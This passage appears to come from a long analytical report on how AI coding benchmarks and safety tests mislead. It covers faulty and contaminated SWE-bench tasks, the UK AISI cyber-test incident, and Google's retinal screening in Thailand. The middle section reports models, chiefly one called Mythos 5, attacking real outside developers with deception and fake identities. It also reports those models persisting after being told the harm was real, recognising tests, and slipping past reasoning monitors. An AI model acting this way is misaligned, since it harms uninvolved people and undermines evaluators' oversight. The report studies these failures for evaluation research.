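| Tests too narrow: they demand details of one particular solution | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests too wide: they check for things the task never asked for | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

One example of a narrow test comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue was a request for pylint's diagrams to show variable types. The tests load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue. A patch that draws the diagrams correctly but gives the function another name fails before the tests check any diagrams.

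One example of a wide test comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. The original pull request fixed three faults in one function, but the task describes only one of them. Models often fixed that one and failed the tests for the other two.

The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%. A model at 80.9% fails about 95 tasks. If those include all 82 faulty ones, it solves about 97% of the other 418 and has less than three points left to gain. On that assumption, the slowdown is very weak evidence about the limits of the models.

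The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, not to all 500. OpenAI chose those tasks because o3, a strong model, kept failing them, and an unfair test is one reason a model fails. The other 362 can't contain many tests that reject good solutions, since o3 usually passed them, but they could contain tests that accept bad solutions, which an audit of failures would not find. If the engineers judged correctly, 16.4% is therefore the minimum share of faulty tasks in the whole benchmark. The research group Epoch AI had estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed".

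### Why solving impossible tasks was a bad sign

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. If a test requires a name that the issue leaves out, an agent can pass by guessing well or by having seen the answer. One such task, from the web framework Django, required a setting called `edit_only`. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added this setting around version 4.1, so its pass on that task is better evidence about its training data than about its skill.

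To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in Verified. GPT-5 had each task's description, tests and gold patch, and could change its approach over 15 turns. One judge model rated how much the answers revealed, and another checked that GPT-5's questions had not given the solution away.

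All three models had memorized some tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix when given part of one sentence from an issue. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of both a task and its solution when given the task's identification number. This is strong evidence that those tasks were in the models' training data. It doesn't show how much that exposure raised their scores, and OpenAI gives no estimate.

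OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026 and urged other developers to do the same, but other companies' scores kept rising. A table in R&D World (2026), taken from the companies' own documents, lists 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview and 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5. A commenter on *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, a LessWrong forum discussion, had thought the benchmark topped out well below 100% and wasn't sure 93.9% was possible.

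Mythos 5 scored 95.5%, which means it failed only 22 or 23 tasks, so it must have passed at least 59 of the 82 that the engineers considered faulty. It may have memorized the answers, or become better at guessing the names a project's developers would choose. The engineers may also have judged some tasks impossible that were not.

Anthropic denies that memorisation explains Mythos Preview's gains. According to *SWE-bench*, an unofficial digest of the company's system card, a Claude model estimated the probability that each patch was memorised. It looked for copied code and distinctive comments, and discounted any overlap that a competent programmer would produce independently. This method should catch the kind of recitation OpenAI found. It is less likely to catch a model that passes some of the narrow tests by remembering one function name and writing the rest of the code itself.

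SWE-bench Verified is now close to saturation. The SWE-bench team agrees that this is true for the leading models and expects every benchmark to saturate eventually, but notes that developers whose models score lower still have room to improve. The team has also released different kinds of tests, including CodeClash and AlgoTune.

### SWE-Bench Pro and an early warning

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. It had found fewer and milder cases of contamination in Pro, and none of the models it probed could reproduce a complete gold patch from memory. Pro comes from the data company Scale AI and has 731 public tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). CAIS also adopted Pro for its dashboard.

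A day later, the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* urged people not to switch to SWE-Bench Pro. Its author had audited 100 random Pro tasks, with Claude doing at least some of the analysis, and found many tests that barely checked the requested feature. One task was to let invited users of the forum software NodeBB register without an email address, but both tests supplied an address. The author guesses that Scale AI collected any code change that touched a test, even if the developers had only adjusted the test to fit new code.

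One test required a wrong answer. In the flipt project, the operator "is not one of" mistakenly did the same thing as "is one of". The developers later corrected both the operator and its test, but the benchmark had copied the earlier test, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail. A commenter on the post who had audited all of Pro judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, reported this on the benchmark's GitHub page and got no reply.

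OpenAI reached a similar view several months later, in the summer of 2026. The best score on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro in mid-June, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Anthropic reported a higher score of 81.2% on 1 September, probably after OpenAI's post.

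Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro for its own reason: some models had copied the solution from the project's stored history of code changes, which they could do without having seen it in training. The firm replaced Pro with a newer benchmark, DeepSWE, in its index of coding agents. With this change, the index score of OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76, which put it ahead of Claude Code running Opus 4.8 without either agent having to improve.

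### What agents and engineers found in Pro

In its audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI ran an automated filter over the instructions, the tests and models' attempts at each task. The filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own opinions before they looked at the filter's analysis.

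| | Verified, engineers | Pro, agents and a researcher | Pro, engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed | 138 | 286 | 286 |
| Judged faulty | 82 | 200 | 249 |
| Share of reviewed tasks | 59% | 70% | 87% |
| Share of the whole benchmark | 16% | 27% | 34% |

Measured as a share of the whole benchmark, Pro had roughly twice Verified's rate of known faults, although OpenAI selected the tasks for review differently in the two audits. OpenAI's headline figures make Pro look like the better benchmark because the 59.4% for Verified is a share of the tasks reviewed, while the "about 30%" for Pro is a share of all its tasks.

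The engineers found more faults than the agents, and they often gave a task several labels where the agents gave one. OpenAI reports that the engineers' judgments overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases, which refers to the kind of fault, such as a vague description or a strict test. The Decoder describes this as agreement in 74% of cases overall, which is easy to misread as agreement about whether a task was broken. From the totals alone, agreement on that question could be between 57% and 83%. The 74% is also not adjusted for chance. If an engineer picked two of four fault labels at random, one of them would match the agents' single label half the time.

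The largest disagreement was over low-coverage tests, which check too little and let incomplete solutions pass. Engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), and the agents did so for 4.1% (30 tasks). One likely reason is that the agents investigated models' attempts and how they commonly failed, which makes unfair tests easier to find than lenient ones, because an incomplete solution that passes leaves no failure to investigate.

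The filter may also have missed lenient tests, since it used records of failed attempts to find suspicious tasks. If so, there are more among the 445 tasks that it didn't flag and nobody reviewed. The LessWrong author, who sampled tasks at random, described lenient tests as the most common problem.

An agent review is still useful if people know what it tends to miss. The agents and the researcher found 200 broken tasks, enough to discredit the benchmark. Human reviewers could then focus on tasks that models pass, where the agents seem weakest.

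### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

The audits of Verified and Pro mostly looked for good patches that the tests reject. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, had people read passing patches to look for bad ones.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) covers 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests 38% of the time (±19 points). METR's staff then read 15 of its patches and found that none was ready to merge into the project's code. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't properly do what the issue asked. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to repair each of the four, while the original developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours to do each task from scratch.

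METR's sample had only four passing patches. Even if half of all passing patches were ready to merge, a random sample of four would include none that were ready about 6% of the time. The reviewers were also METR staff, and their standards might differ from those of the maintainers who decide which changes each project accepts.

METR's next study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models for 95 of Verified's 500 tasks, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each patch. Of these patches, 265 had passed the automatic tests.

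The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had accepted years earlier. This time they accepted only 68%. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores were on average 24 points lower under maintainer review than under the automatic tests, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

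Some rejected patches were untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or did not fix the problem, which the tests were supposed to catch. METR found a similar gap when it counted any patch that maintainers rated more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, so minor objections alone do not explain the gap.

However, the 68% baseline comes from only 47 patches, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR's confidence intervals don't account for. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would have an adjusted score of 62% if the true baseline were 55%, and 42% if it were 81%. The agents also had only one attempt, while human developers normally get feedback and revise. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems and doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which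 is now several generations old.

METR also had maintainers read 31 patches that had failed the tests. They found valid patches for only one of the 27 tasks involved, or 3.7%. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding that at least 16% of Verified is faulty. OpenAI's engineers looked for tests that could reject a valid solution, while METR's maintainers checked whether the tests had done so. A patch that fails an unfair test can still be wrong. The 95% confidence interval for one in 27 also reaches 19%, which is above OpenAI's minimum of 16%.

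### Correcting a score for both errors

A benchmark can reject good patches and accept bad ones at the same time. If s is the share of patches that pass the tests, a the share of passing patches that a careful reader would reject, and b the share of failing patches that the reader would accept, then

Corrected score = s × (1 − a) + (1 − s) × b

Suppose a model passes 80% of tasks, and reviewers reject 10% of its passing patches and accept 40% of its failing ones. The corrected score is 0.72 + 0.08, or 80%, the same as before, even though the tests gave the wrong result for 16% of the patches.

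The next model passes 88%, but its developers trained it on similar tests, and readers now reject 20% of its passing patches. If they still accept 40% of the failing ones, the corrected score is about 75%. The published score has risen eight points while the corrected score has fallen five. A team that measured the two kinds of error once and assumed they would keep cancelling out would miss the decline.

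To estimate both a and b, somebody has to read random samples of both passes and failures, and repeat this for each new generation of models. For the first invented model, reading 100 of each would give the corrected score a margin of error of about five points.

The start-up Datacurve ran a similar audit of Pro, but used an LLM judge as the reader. Ten agent set-ups each attempted 30 random tasks three times. According to the judge, Pro's tests rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of incorrect ones. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reports this as a wrong verdict on about a third of attempts, which appears to be the sum of the two percentages. If they are shares of the correct and incorrect solutions respectively, the overall error rate must be between 8.5% and 24%.

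Datacurve also had a reason to find fault with Pro, because it makes DeepSWE, the benchmark that replaced Pro in the Artificial Analysis index. The same judge found error rates of only 1.1% and 0.3% in DeepSWE.

### Coding measures in September 2026

Leading laboratories have not agreed on a successor. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, still reports SWE-bench Pro, as well as DeepSWE, FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and several other benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, which The Next Web (2026) covered on 4 September, includes no version of SWE-bench. The scores below come from OpenAI's announcement.

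| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (technical and scientific work at a command line) | 57.9% | 55.8% | 52.6% | 19.1% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 74.1% | 67.4% | 73.7% | 73.8% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | 64.5% | 63.6% | 63.6% | 56.3% |

DeepSWE's developers tried to avoid the faults of earlier benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, they wrote its 113 tasks from scratch, kept the solutions out of the public projects, and wrote the tests by hand to check what the code does, however it is structured. Yet when Anthropic's staff read Fable 5.1's failed attempts, they found valid solutions that the hidden tests had rejected, some of them more thorough than the task required. Anthropic doesn't say how many there were, and it had an interest in finding them because its new model had scored below its older ones. OpenAI's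 engineers raised the same objection to Verified, so it deserves an independent check.

DeepSWE's scores are another reason to check its tasks. When the benchmark launched, GPT-5.5 led with 70%, 16 points ahead of its nearest competitor (VentureBeat). By September, three of the four models in the table were within half a point of one another, although one of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, is far behind the other two on Terminal-Bench. The two benchmarks may test different skills, but scores also cluster when the tasks that models haven't solved are faulty. With 113 tasks, each score has a margin of error of about eight points, so DeepSWE can't rank the three models.

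FrontierCode makes expert judgment part of the scoring. Maintainers of the projects wrote its 150 tasks. A patch must pass hidden tests before it earns credit on a list of quality criteria, some of which an LLM judge checks. An edit to a file outside the task's scope counts as a failure, even if the edit is helpful. This scoring method directly addresses METR's complaint, but it also turns one view of good work into a fixed rule. Fable 5.1 did worse when it had more time to think, because it made more small, unrequested improvements.

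Anthropic found that telling the model to be brief reduced these edits, but reported scores without that instruction. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra with an instruction to avoid unrelated changes and write "clean, mergeable code", similar to the one it uses in its Codex product. Astra's 0.9-point lead over Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode could therefore come from the instruction.

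## From one incident to measured rates: the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests

SWE-bench scores an agent only on its final code, not on how it produced that code. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar gap in its cyber evaluations, whose results show only whether an agent can retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In July 2026, some agents taking one of these tests also acted against real people and organisations on the internet, without being asked to.

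UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models. The Institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those runs to its model Claude Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
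| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into an open-source project whose developers had no connection with the test, and deceived people in the attempt. A maintainer rejected the code, and the Institute has found no evidence of real-world harm. The Institute had allowed internet access and switched off the companies' cyber safety filters to learn the full extent of what the models could do.

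General security monitoring caught the behaviour on 28 July, when it flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff found out why by reading the agent's transcript, which showed what they could not have learned from the score. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the run ended when the model used up its text allowance, which looks like any other failed attempt. The Institute has since scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

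Nine of 43 runs is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. They were not, because one agent left public messages that later agents found and used. Some runs also had faulty instructions that forbade the intended solution. In seven of the ten Mythos 5 runs with this fault, the model tried the forbidden route anyway, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The fault doesn't fully explain the unsanctioned actions, since the model also took them in some runs where it had the instructions it needed (UK AISI). Even so, 21% is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way in a sound test.

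### Turning an explanation into an experiment

The Institute's follow-up was in effect an exploratory sequential design, in which qualitative analysis comes before measurement. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) starts from the transcript of the most serious run. Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", which suggested that it attacked them because it thought they were simulated characters in the exercise. If so, the attacks should stop once the model learns that the people are real.

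Long tasks produce more text than a model can take in at once, so an agent periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers took a summary from just before a key step in the attack, edited it, and let the model continue from there for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access supplied the results of the model's actions.

Every version replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones. The researchers then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to 16, for 225 runs per model. They also gave the model the edited summaries with a direct question in place of the task.

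With about four clarifications that its target was a real, unrelated person, Mythos 5 became more likely than not to say, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But the clarifications had no measurable effect on its attack rate. Even with all 16, it continued in 25 runs out of 25, so the true rate in this set-up is probably above 86%. This is strong evidence that the attacks did not come from an innocent mistake about who the maintainer was.

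Another version added a section ordering the model not to attack. Mythos 5 continued in three of 25 runs, or 12%, with an interval from about 3% to 31%. The model could evidently take in new text and usually obeyed an order, but it did not stop when given facts about harm.

The set-up may overstate how persistent the model is. The edited summaries still contained plans for continuing, so the model had conflicting notes. An operator would also normally put limits in the instructions, where they carry more weight. The count of continued attacks includes runs in which the model only prepared for an attack.

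Mythos 5 was the worst case, but in the main comparison six of seven models frequently continued in situations where they answered that doing so would harm real people. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and behaviour was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

### Counting bad arguments

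Another explanation was that Mythos 5 reasoned its way to whatever conclusion let it continue the task, which Järviniemi and colleagues call "motivated reasoning". They read the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and had an LLM judge count them.

In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 34%, it argued circularly that the exercise must be solvable and that the maintainer must therefore be part of it. In 12%, it took dates in 2026 as a sign of a fake environment, even though Anthropic had released the model in June 2026.

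All the invalid arguments supported the wrong conclusion, that the maintainer was simulated. An answer that correctly identifies the maintainer as real doesn't need any of these arguments, so the count partly measures wrong answers and is weaker evidence of bias than it seems.

Changes within a run are better evidence. The researchers went back to the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications and questioned Mythos 5 after every turn. The longer it had been attacking, the more often it said the maintainer was simulated. An LLM judge, Claude Opus 5, then assessed only what the model had seen during each run. In 18 runs the new evidence counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise, in six it was neutral, and in one it supported a link. Mythos 5's stated belief therefore mostly moved away from the evidence. Some of the 25 verdicts need human review because the judge comes from the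 same company as the model.

### From one scenario to a hundred

All of these reruns start partway through one unusual transcript. To test whether the behaviour was more general, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models on 100 simulated cyber exercises, each with a specified target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. The table shows how often each model tried to complete an attack on somebody outside the exercise and, when it did not, the main explanation in its written reasoning.

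| Model | Runs | Attempted a full attack | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
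| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be difficult, while Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that it would be wrong or outside the task. A more capable model that reasoned like GPT-5.5 might go ahead with the attack. The rates for OpenAI's later models, 7% and then 32%, are consistent with this but don't prove it. Opus 4.8's 8% may be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs reached the text limit before they were due to end.

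The Institute had already used this kind of simulation to test GPT-6 Astra before its public release, as UK AISI describes in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Within two months, a failure that people had discovered by reading had become a pre-release test, which is the sort of feedback Weidinger and colleagues wanted.

A model's measured attack rate depends on where the runs start and how an unsanctioned action is defined. Both differ across the figures for Mythos 5, which were 21% of runs in the original evaluation, 60% in the new scenarios and 100% in reruns from just before a key step. The scenario matters as much as the starting point. In Anthropic's own misconfigured exercise, built after earlier incidents, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, but their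 rates were 1% or less in the Institute's scenarios.

### Anthropic's reading of the transcripts

Anthropic examined the July transcripts separately, although the two teams discussed their findings. It also replayed the most serious run from several points, without real internet access. Bot Mutiny reports that the results depended heavily on timing.

| Where the replay began | Transcript unchanged | Transcript edited to mention real people |
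|---|---|---|
| Early | Began the attack in 83% of replays | Began it in 13% |
| Middle or late in the attack | Stopped in 2% of replays | Stopped in 5% |

The early replays do not contradict the Institute's finding that such information made no difference, because Järviniemi and colleagues intervened after the model had already taken steps against the maintainer. At that stage, the two sets of results agree. Anthropic suggests a kind of "momentum", in which a model continues a course of action because it has already started.

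But the early and late edits differed in content as well as timing. The early one changed the model's reasoning to say that its actions might harm real people, while the late one changed the record to show that the developers were real. A model may be more inclined to follow its own earlier thoughts. Inserting one identical sentence at many points in the run would separate the effect of timing from that of content.

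Anthropic's September 2026 study of other incidents came closer to such a test. Researchers reminded Mythos 5 to deal only with the systems named in its task. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in the transcript, and in 40% when it came three turns earlier (Anthropic). This supports the momentum explanation. It also means that an instruction at the start of a ten-hour task may have little effect by the end.

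Both organisations found biased reasoning and found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they compared, but they gave different weight to the test's faults. Anthropic considered the model's overreach somewhat less severe than in an earlier incident because the faulty instructions had made success within the rules "very difficult, if not impossible". It judged the dishonesty in the July run to be worse than any it had seen before.

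They also disagree about why the newer models began the attack in only 0% to 13% of Anthropic's replays. Anthropic suggests better training may be responsible, while the Institute says it can't rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised a test (XenoSpectrum). Anthropic knows far more about how it trained the models, but it has a commercial interest in the answer. METR is due to review the transcripts independently.

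### Better behaviour or better recognition of tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If it affects behaviour, the measured rate mixes two rates:

Measured attack rate = q × a + (1 − q) × b

Here q is the share of runs in which the model recognises the test, a is its attack rate in those runs, and b is its attack rate in the other runs, which is the rate that matters outside tests.

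Suppose a model never attacks when it recognises a test and otherwise attacks 60% of the time. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 90% of tests instead of 2%, the measured attack rate drops from 59% to 6%, even though the successor is no safer in real use. As with benchmark contamination, the test is unchanged but no longer measures what it used to.

Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in only 2% of its runs on the 100 scenarios. The newer Anthropic models raised it much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues decline to attribute the lower attack rates to better alignment. But recognition could explain the whole fall only if the models recognised nearly every test. In the invented example, the successor would have to recognise more than 98% of tests to reach Opus 5's measured rate of 1%.

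A model may also suspect that it is being tested without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that tools for examining a model's internal activity indicated this in about 29% of transcripts from an earlier model, Mythos Preview.

When the Institute asked Mythos 5 afterwards about the purpose of the exercise, the model identified an alignment test 45% of the time. It had mentioned one unprompted 2% of the time. Neither figure is a clean estimate of q, and the question itself may arouse suspicion.

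The Institute had seen this gap before, when it tested whether coding assistants would sabotage safety research. It found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. A preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 was less likely than Claude Sonnet 4.5 to mention that it was being tested, but both could distinguish evaluation from deployment. A model's failure to mention a test is therefore poor evidence that it can't recognise one. The Institute also warned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, which these tests could miss.

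Suspicion can also push the measured rate up. A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may attack because it expects no harm to follow. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its measured rate of 32% may exaggerate what it would do on a real network. The attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, even if Astra thought they were harmless. The comparison with the newer Claude models is uncertain because Astra's rate may be too high and theirs too low.

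Evidence from training could help to show whether a model is behaving better or getting better at recognising evaluations. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on an evaluation it had kept out of training. This result is more informative than a trend across releases, where many things change at once, but a model might recognise that evaluation too.

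According to Bot Mutiny, the Institute has committed to running such evaluations without internet access until it has stronger controls. This protects the public, but a closed network gives a model more clues that it is being tested. Evaluators could run each new model alongside older ones on both familiar and new scenarios. If the new model attacks much less than the older ones, but only in the familiar scenarios, a likely reason is that it recognizes them.

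### What written reasoning can show

Models like these write out their reasoning before they act, in text called a chain of thought. Both investigations depended on it. The researchers used it to find a possible explanation, which they then tested, and to distinguish GPT-5.5's zero from Opus 5.5's. It can also show that a model had noticed a fact, such as the presence of a real user.

It can't establish on its own why the model acted. Anthropic learned this from its earlier incidents, in which Claude models entered real outside systems during tests. In July 2026, the company said Claude seemed to have attacked because the model believed the targets were simulated. By September, the company regretted making such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed" (Anthropic).

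Experiments had changed its view. In one of those incidents, Mythos 5 described only 1% of the evidence it encountered as a sign of the real internet. When researchers showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, without the earlier context, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. The model could interpret the evidence correctly but did not do so during the task.

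In another experiment, the researchers strengthened the signs that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to a harmful plan. The share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead with the plan in about 45% of replays both with and without the stronger signs. If the written belief had been driving the decision, that rate should have changed too. An explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the original plan in every replay, although in 22% of them the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

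Missing reasoning is hard to interpret too. In the Institute's reruns of the July incident, 11% to 57% of the attacking runs, depending on the model, contained explicit reasoning about real-world harm. The other runs may show carelessness, or the models may have considered harm without writing about it.

Follow-up questions have their own bias. Normally, 13% of Mythos 5's answers included an admission of possible harm, but this rose to 27% when the researchers described the answer as a private note that operators would not read. Tools for examining the model's internals don't depend on its self-reports, but they can produce false explanations, and Anthropic treats their results as weak evidence.

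These limits affect monitoring as well as research. Anthropic tested automatic monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had written that the environment was simulated, which led the monitors to conclude that no real harm was occurring. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat a harmful action as important evidence of a fault even when the model has written that its environment is simulated. Models also make this claim in ordinary work, and OpenAI found it in 0.76% of its internal traffic.

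## Screening for diabetic eye disease in Thailand and India

Google's system for reading photographs of the retina has been studied in real use, whereas the cyber tests could not show how models would behave outside a simulation. Between 2018 and 2025, researchers published evaluations of the system on stored images, in Thai clinics and in routine use in India, and one team watched Thai nurses work with it.

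The system screens for diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Early treatment can prevent blindness. A nurse photographs each eye, and the system grades the disease as absent, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative (the most advanced stage). It also checks for diabetic macular oedema, swelling near the centre of the retina. If a photograph is too poor to read, the system marks it "ungradable".

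Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 1,500 ophthalmologists, only 200 of them retinal specialists. Its national screening programme began in 2013 and aimed to screen 60% of people with diabetes in each region. It has screened fewer than half each year, partly because it lacks trained graders.

### Accuracy on stored photographs

*Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Raumviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2018) compares the system with 13 of the programme's own graders, one for each health region, using 29,943 archived images of 7,517 patients from the programme. Retinal specialists decided the correct grade when a disagreement could affect a referral, and checked a sample of the other images.

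| Disease to detect | System: sensitivity | Graders: sensitivity | System: specificity | Graders: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or worse retinopathy | 97.0% | 74.0% | 95.7% | 98.2% |
| Severe or worse retinopathy, or macular oedema | 92.7% | 60.3% | 97.6% | 99.7% |

The graders missed 26% of the images with moderate or worse disease, and the system missed 3%. Individual graders caught from 41% to 95%. When the system and a grader agreed and no specialist checked the image, their shared grade counted as correct, so mistakes that both made may have gone unnoticed, but that could hardly explain a gap of 23 points.

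These scores leave out 4,595 images, about 15% of the total, that the system, the grader or both had called ungradable. The researchers expected some rejections and had allowed for 20% of images being ungradable when they planned the size of the study. Leaving these images out is a reasonable way to compare skill at grading. But the images came from an archive and the patients had already gone home, so rejecting an image did not affect them. No clinic in the study had used the system, so the archive held no information about what a clinic would do with a patient whose image it rejected.

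### Eight months in the clinics

Beede, Baylor and colleagues studied the system in 11 Thai clinics by observing and interviewing nurses (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020). They visited regularly over eight months (Beede, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, 2020).

Before the system arrived, nurses emailed normal-looking photographs to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks, and usually heard back one or two weeks later. Some sent worrying images by instant message and typically waited days for a reply. One nurse could recognise an abnormal eye but said, "I don't know what to call it." Nurses hoped the system would teach them to grade images and support their readings when doctors dismissed them (Beede and colleagues).

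The system could in principle give a result in under ten minutes, but it rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), an article in MIT Technology Review. Google had trained it on high-quality scans, while nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Each image also had to be sent over the clinic's internet connection. One nurse described patients who had been waiting since six in the morning at a clinic that screened only ten people in its first two hours.

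Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people without a car or paid leave. Nurses spent time retaking or editing photographs and resented sending away patients whose eyes looked healthy to them.

The nurses may have been wrong about some of the images the system rejected. In the 2018 study, specialists re-examined about 1,000 images after the system and a grader disagreed about whether they were readable, and agreed with the system 71.5% of the time. Interviews can't establish how many rejections were justified, but they are much better evidence of the burden a rejection places on the patient, whether or not the system was right.

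### Perfect grading and three times the referrals

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 need to see a specialist. The system never makes a mistake on an image it grades. The clinic refers everyone whose images the system rejects, and disease is as common among them as among the rest. If r is the share of patients with rejected images and p is the share who need a specialist, then

Referral rate = r + (1 − r) × p

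| Patients with rejected images | People referred | Referred without needing it | Share of referrals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| 8% | 172 | 72 | 58% |
| 21% | 289 | 189 | 35% |
| 39% | 451 | 351 | 22% |

Sensitivity and specificity on graded images are 100% in every row, but at a rejection rate of 21%, the specialist's workload almost triples. At that rate, specificity would be 79% if the clinic counted all 900 healthy patients instead of only those whose images were graded.

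*AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2026 review in Retinal Physician, gives the rates for images in Thailand as 8% to 39%. If that range reflects differences between clinics, a nurse at the worst clinic would learn little from an average of about a fifth.

The published rates are also per image, while the example uses numbers of patients. If each of a patient's two images independently had a 21% chance of being rejected, and one rejection were enough for a referral, 38% of patients would have to travel. The true figure is probably lower, because a problem that spoils the photograph of one eye will often affect the other.

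### The trial in nine clinics

The fieldwork led to one documented change during the accuracy trial. The researchers amended the protocol so that an ungradable image no longer triggered an automatic referral, and eye specialists instead reviewed the image alongside the patient's medical records (Beede). The team also considered training nurses to use their own judgment in borderline cases and adjusting the model to handle imperfect images.

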